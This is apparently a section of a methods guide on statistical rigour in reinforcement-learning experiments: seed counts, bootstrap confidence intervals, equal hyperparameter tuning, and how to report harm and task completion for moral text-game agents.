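Random variation between training runs can easily hide small content effects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings except the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), even though the groups differed only in their seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper on deep reinforcement learning in their review, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

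The standard error of an average over n runs is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose completion in the invented example has a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 runs per arm, the 95% interval for a difference between two arms is about ±3 points. That is narrow enough to detect the search effect of 9 points but too wide to detect a content effect of 1 point. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 190 runs per arm.

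Patterson and colleagues suggest starting corresponding runs in each arm from the same random conditions and analysing the differences within each pair. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed for the same precision.

Practice has improved since 2017. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now typically report 5 to 20 runs, but tuning and implementation details still make it hard to isolate what a new method contributes.

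### Intervals, averages and individual games

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that a reliable median score across the games took 50 to 100 runs. Since few teams can afford that, they recommend a stratified bootstrap, which pools information across games:

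1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has, with replacement.
2. Calculate the estimate from this artificial sample.
3. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their tests, this gave good intervals with as few as 10 runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. Researchers should calculate the interval for the effect itself, such as the content effect, because the intervals of two arms can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. This interval applies only to the games in the study. To estimate the effect in other games, researchers need to resample the games as well, which would have mattered for GALAD's 4% gain.

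Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It suits task scores, where one unusual game can dominate an ordinary average. It could be misleading for harm, because the worst quarter of runs, which it drops, may contain most of the harm. *Starcross* and *Moonmist* accounted for half of the reduction under CMPS. A paper should therefore report the ordinary average for harm, the result for every game, and the share of runs that exceed each level of harm.

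The six arms, two tests and three versions of the game allow dozens of comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Patterson and colleagues advise stating the hypothesis before the experiment, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. With nine main comparisons, for instance, a simple correction replaces each 95% confidence interval with a wider 99.4% interval.

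### Equal tuning

A team usually spends more time tuning its own method than tuning the alternatives. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of two robot-control algorithms, with 30 runs instead of five. After they tuned the older algorithm properly, it was competitive with the newer one and probably better when neither used an initial period of random exploration. The newer algorithm's code included 10,000 steps of this exploration, but its paper didn't mention them. A study of search effects has to rule out unreported search aids like this one.

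The team should try the same number of hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates, for every arm, and should retune an agent after removing a component from its training. All arms should also use the same code. Henderson and colleagues found that three implementations of one algorithm, with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning on one set of games and evaluating on another, because the choice of games can dramatically change the overall results. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested five Jiminy Cricket games for tuning (*Zork I*, *Stationfall*, *Enchanter*, *Suspect* and *Sherlock*), which leaves 20 for evaluation.

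### What to publish

Learning curves help to separate the two effects. A gain from pruning often shrinks as the unconstrained agent catches up, so reporting only an early score may exaggerate the gain, and reporting only the final score may miss it. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, an agent without a mask learned to control a simulated drone much more slowly than an agent with one of the masks, but ended with about the same reward. The curves should also show harm. CMPS did less harm than CALM at every stage of training, which matters when training itself can hurt people.

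Researchers should decide in advance which point on the training curve counts as the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm had appeared better than another largely because its developers reported its best score during training instead of its final one. If researchers choose the point where a moral agent's score is highest, they could also select a point where it is unusually harmful or harmless.

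The results table should list harm and completion in separate columns, and Phan and colleagues advise dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length. The table should also count beneficial acts, because a constraint that just makes an agent passive would reduce both harmful and beneficial acts. The Jiminy Cricket labels cover beneficial acts, and *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* reports that GALAD's harmful acts outnumbered its beneficial ones even after training.

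The full design takes 360 training runs, with 20 for each of six arms in each of three versions of a game. Patterson and colleagues argue that a team without the resources to run an experiment properly should run a smaller one that it can do properly. A smaller design with only the unconstrained, value-based and size-matched random arms, in the version where harm is useful, needs 60 runs and still provides all the estimates.
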